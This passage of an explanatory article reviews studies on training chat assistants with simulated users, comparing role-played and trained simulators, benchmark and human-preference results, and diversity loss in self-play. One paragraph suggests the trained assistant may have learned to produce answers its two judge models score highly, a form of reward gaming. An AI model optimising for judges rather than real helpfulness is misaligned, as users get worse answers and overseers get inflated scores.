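- a role-played simulator that continued from a real person's opening message
- the same again, but with a persona that was impatient, careless at typing or prone to asking for things the assistant couldn't do (some conversations kept the default persona)
- a trained simulator, fine-tuned on WildChat, that also continued from a real opening message

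Each conversation had at most five user messages. Two judge models then read it along with the user intent, which the assistant never saw, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The assistant had five conversations from each starting point, and training made its replies more likely in conversations that scored above the average of the five and less likely in those that scored below it. If the scores were 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the average would be 6.4, so the replies in the last two conversations would become more likely. All five conversations used the same persona so that none could score higher just because its user was easier. A full training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

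Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Participants sent at least five messages. After each message, they saw replies from two of three assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued from it.

People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the plain role-played simulator over the starting assistant. It won 50.6% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the trained simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the starting assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-played simulator, and both intervals were above 50%. Participants often described its replies as more personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long.

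The comparison between the two trained assistants isn't entirely fair to role-play. The plain role-played simulator wrote its own opening messages, while the trained simulator started from real messages, so some of the difference may come from the openings. The study with people also left out the better role-played simulators, though a benchmark included them.

### How much the openings and personas contribute

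WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat conversations that the researchers kept out of training. The assistant reads a real conversation and writes the next reply. Three models that had not judged the training conversations then check the reply against a list of about eleven requirements. One assistant beats another on a task if its reply meets more of them.

| Training | Requirements met | Win rate over the starting assistant |
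|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-played simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained simulator, real openings | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The assistant trained with the trained simulator met 7.9 points more of the requirements than the one trained with the plain role-played simulator. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points, and the messages that follow account for the other 4.9. Personas recovered only 1.1 points, and the assistant trained with them won 51.0% of its comparisons with the one trained without them, which could be chance. Role-play with real openings and personas still clearly improved the starting assistant, so the 51% result with people doesn't show that role-played simulators are useless for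 training.

The last row of the table challenges the use of simulators in general, because the researchers trained that assistant without one. They gave it real conversations up to some point, had it write one reply, and used the same judges to reward it. It did about as well as the best simulator-trained assistant, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. WildBench favours this method because the test has the same format as the training, and scoring a single reply gives no credit for a question that would improve a later answer. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the trained simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. No human participants compared the two.

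Using the trained simulator instead of the plain role-played one improved the assistant most in creative writing (12.9 points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). It made no statistically significant difference in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in these subjects depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, while success in open-ended tasks depends on adapting to the user. After training, the assistant was more specific, clearer and more culturally sensitive than before, but its calculations and code were no more accurate.

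### Does a bigger simulator help?

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulator's model. With trained simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. With newer models role-playing users, the figures were 57.5% at 14 billion parameters and 59.2% at 32 billion. The researchers conclude that increasing model size helps trained simulators but not role-playing ones.

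The assistant trained with the larger of the two newer role-played simulators won 53.3% of its comparisons with the assistant trained with the smaller one, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the larger model probably helped slightly. Doubling the size of the simulator trained on people's messages, from 7 to 14 billion parameters, made no clear difference. But the assistant trained with the largest role-played simulator scored slightly lower than the one that used the smallest trained simulator, so using a bigger model is a poor substitute for training on people's messages.

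They also compared each simulator's realism with the quality of the assistant it produced. Simulators whose messages were closer in meaning to real ones, and which ended conversations at more realistic points, tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's word length or capitalisation did not predict better results. There were too few simulators to show that these patterns hold generally.

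### What the assistant never gets to practise

In reinforcement learning, an assistant learns only from the situations it encounters, which the simulator helps determine. If simulated users are predictable, the assistant gets little practice with confused follow-ups, missing details or abrupt changes of plan. The role-played simulator was prompted to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes, but evidently this didn't reproduce the variety of real users.

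A simple calculation shows how such a simulator could discourage an assistant from asking questions. Suppose that asking for clarification raises the judge's score by 3 points when the user has left out a necessary detail, and lowers it by 1 point when nothing is missing. If users leave out a detail in a proportion m of conversations, the average effect of always asking is

3m − (1 − m) = 4m − 1

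Asking a clarifying question gains 0.6 points on average with real users who leave something out 40% of the time, but loses 0.6 points with a simulator that does so only 10% of the time. Training on that simulator would therefore discourage asking. An assistant could learn to ask only when something is missing, but the simulator would give it few chances to practise. Suh and colleagues measured preferences and the quality of replies, so we can't tell from their results whether their best assistant asked better questions.

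Their tests with unfamiliar simulated users do fit the general explanation. In these tests, the judges from training scored whole conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with the trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
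| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The second trained simulator learned from later WildChat conversations, and none of the assistants was trained with it. The three trained assistants scored almost the same with the plain role-played user, so a developer who tested only with that user would miss the differences between them. The researchers also compared the assistant trained using the trained simulator to one trained on role-play from real openings. The first assistant's lead grew over the conversation when a trained simulator played the user, but stayed about the same with the role-played user.

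These scores also raise doubts about the judges. They scored the assistant 12 points higher after training with plain role-play, even when it talked to the trained simulator, but people didn't prefer it to the starting assistant. The tasks were different, which may explain some of the disagreement. The assistant may also have learned to give answers that these two judges score highly, since it had trained on their scores.

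A trained simulator has learned only from people's reactions to older chatbots, so it may become less realistic as the assistant improves. To limit this problem, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a point within a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. But a clarifying question may not help within so few turns, so the assistant might not learn to ask it.

### Do other studies find the same advantage?

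Naous, Boutilier and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and smaller simulators, starting every simulated conversation from a real opening. The assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training. After training with a role-played simulator, it met 39.8% or 40.5%, depending on whether the reward came from a separate judge or from the simulator's own ratings. With trained simulators, it met between 40.6% and 41.4%. Trained simulators again produced a better assistant than role-play did, but role-play alone produced most of the improvement. The two teams used different simulators and rewards, so it is hard to tell why the advantage of trained simulators was smaller than in the earlier study.

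The same experiment suggests that trained simulators can save computation by rating replies themselves. A simulator that rated the assistant as it went along needed less than half the computation of one that relied on a separate judge, and the assistant scored no lower.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and on behaviours such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually changing what counts as success. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight test environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The simulator-trained agents did better with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which had been used in training, but no people tested the agents. GPT-5.5 is a far more capable model than the simulator, so this is further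 evidence that a good assistant isn't necessarily a good simulated user for training.

Phan and colleagues then used the simulator's reactions more directly. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training gave extra weight to the words in the agent's reply that became more probable when a copy of the agent was given the note. This raised the average to 31.1. The method lets the agent learn from what a simulated user thought but didn't say, although those thoughts are only as realistic as the simulator.

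Of the three studies, only the one with 283 participants shows a benefit for people. Its assistant was very small by current standards, its participants worked on writing tasks, and everything was in English. The trained simulator, the openings and the WildBench benchmark all came from WildChat, which may have exaggerated the simulator's advantage on WildBench, but not with the human participants.

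### Do later models ask a narrower range of questions?

A model trained on generated questions may later write the questions for the next model, and each round could lose some of the unusual ones. Researchers call the general problem model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in performance as developers train each generation of models on more generated data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output loses the diversity and structure of the original data.

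Chance alone can produce the first stage. If a type of question has a probability p of appearing each time, the probability that it is missing from a sample of n questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A type of question that makes up one in every 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it were missing, a model that learned only from that sample and reproduced its proportions exactly would never ask that type of question. Real models could still ask it, because they can combine what they have learned in new ways and they keep knowledge from earlier training. The calculation shows why rare questions are vulnerable, but not how quickly a chatbot would lose them.

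The closest measurements come from self-play, in which one copy of a model writes problems and another tries to solve them. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, studied a method of this kind called R-Zero. If the solver gets a problem right with probability p, the writer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½| − a penalty for repetition

A problem that the solver gets right half the time earns 1 point before the penalty, and one it gets right 90% of the time earns 0.2. The writer therefore learns to produce problems at the limit of the solver's ability. These are exam questions, since the writer isn't rewarded for learning the answer.

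Despite the penalty, the problems quickly became more alike. A diversity score based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose again only as the problems became much longer, and longer texts naturally contain more different word pairs. The problems also became harder for a fixed model to solve, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to length rather than deeper reasoning.

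*R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways such systems can appear more varied than they are. A repetition penalty that compares only the problems in the current batch lets the writer return to old types in later rounds. A penalty based on wording misses problems that require the same reasoning in different words. A curious person might also repeat a question, but usually because the first answer didn't help.

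Narrowing isn't always harmful. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) describes a model that trained repeatedly on its own correct solutions and became more accurate while its solutions became less varied. Having fewer ways to solve an equation may be acceptable if more answers are correct, but a simulator that asks fewer kinds of questions gives an assistant less varied practice.

It is still conjecture that chatbots have begun to ask a narrower range of questions because they learned from generated ones. None of these studies follows ordinary users' questions through several generations of assistants. Preference training could also make assistants ask fewer questions, so a measured decline would not reveal the cause. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that the examples a self-play system starts with change the range of questions it generates, but leaves open whether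 repeated rounds amplify the biases in those examples.

### Mixing real and generated questions

The standard remedy, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep real human data in the training data. This should work because, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), each generation of models loses some information about the original data when the training set has a fixed size, and regularly adding new real data can replace what was lost.

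Theory gives no simple rule for how much generated data to mix with human data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof concerns how far a model can eventually improve under particular assumptions, so it doesn't mean that a small amount of generated data ruins a dataset. Self-play systems improve without any human-written problems, at least for a while.

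Yu and colleagues tested small amounts of human data. In their system, R-Few, the writer saw between zero and five human problems before writing each new one, and the solver trained on both kinds. The human problems came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 from the web. These are average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
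| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Self-play without human problems (R-Zero) | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Self-play with 1% of the human problems | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| Self-play with 5% of the human problems | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All the human problems, using another method | 54.3 | 56.0 |

When the mixture included some human problems, the diversity and length of the generated problems stayed stable. The larger model did about as well with 5% of the human problems as with all of them, but the smaller model did clearly better with the full collection. R-Few also limited the solver's training to problems of medium difficulty and gave the writer some initial training, so the human problems may not account for all of the improvement over R-Zero.

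The outside material may not need to be questions. SPICE, another self-play system, has the writer base its problems on documents from a large collection. It scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one, close to R-Few's results. Documents can keep a writer from repeating the same topics, but they don't show what people are confused about. That limitation matters more for training a conversational assistant than for teaching mathematics.

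The choice of human problems also affects what a model learns. When Yu and colleagues used problems from only one subject, the model generally improved most in that subject, although mathematics problems also helped in many others. If the same holds for conversation, a few thousand human questions about programming would do little to prepare an assistant to answer worried patients' questions.

Developers can also mix real and generated material within a single training example. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues combined human questions with generated answers, and Suh and colleagues combined real openings with simulated follow-ups. Both combinations did better than the fully generated versions in most comparisons. These experiments don't include a test that keeps the total number of questions fixed, varies the proportion written by people, and then has people use the resulting assistants.

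New human questions are also becoming harder to collect. When Suh and colleagues prepared the later WildChat conversations, they removed 768,835 of the 1,016,665 in English (76%) because their opening messages contained frequently repeated phrases. This kind of filter can remove a template that someone has sent thousands of times, but it would miss a question that a person had another chatbot write and sent only once.
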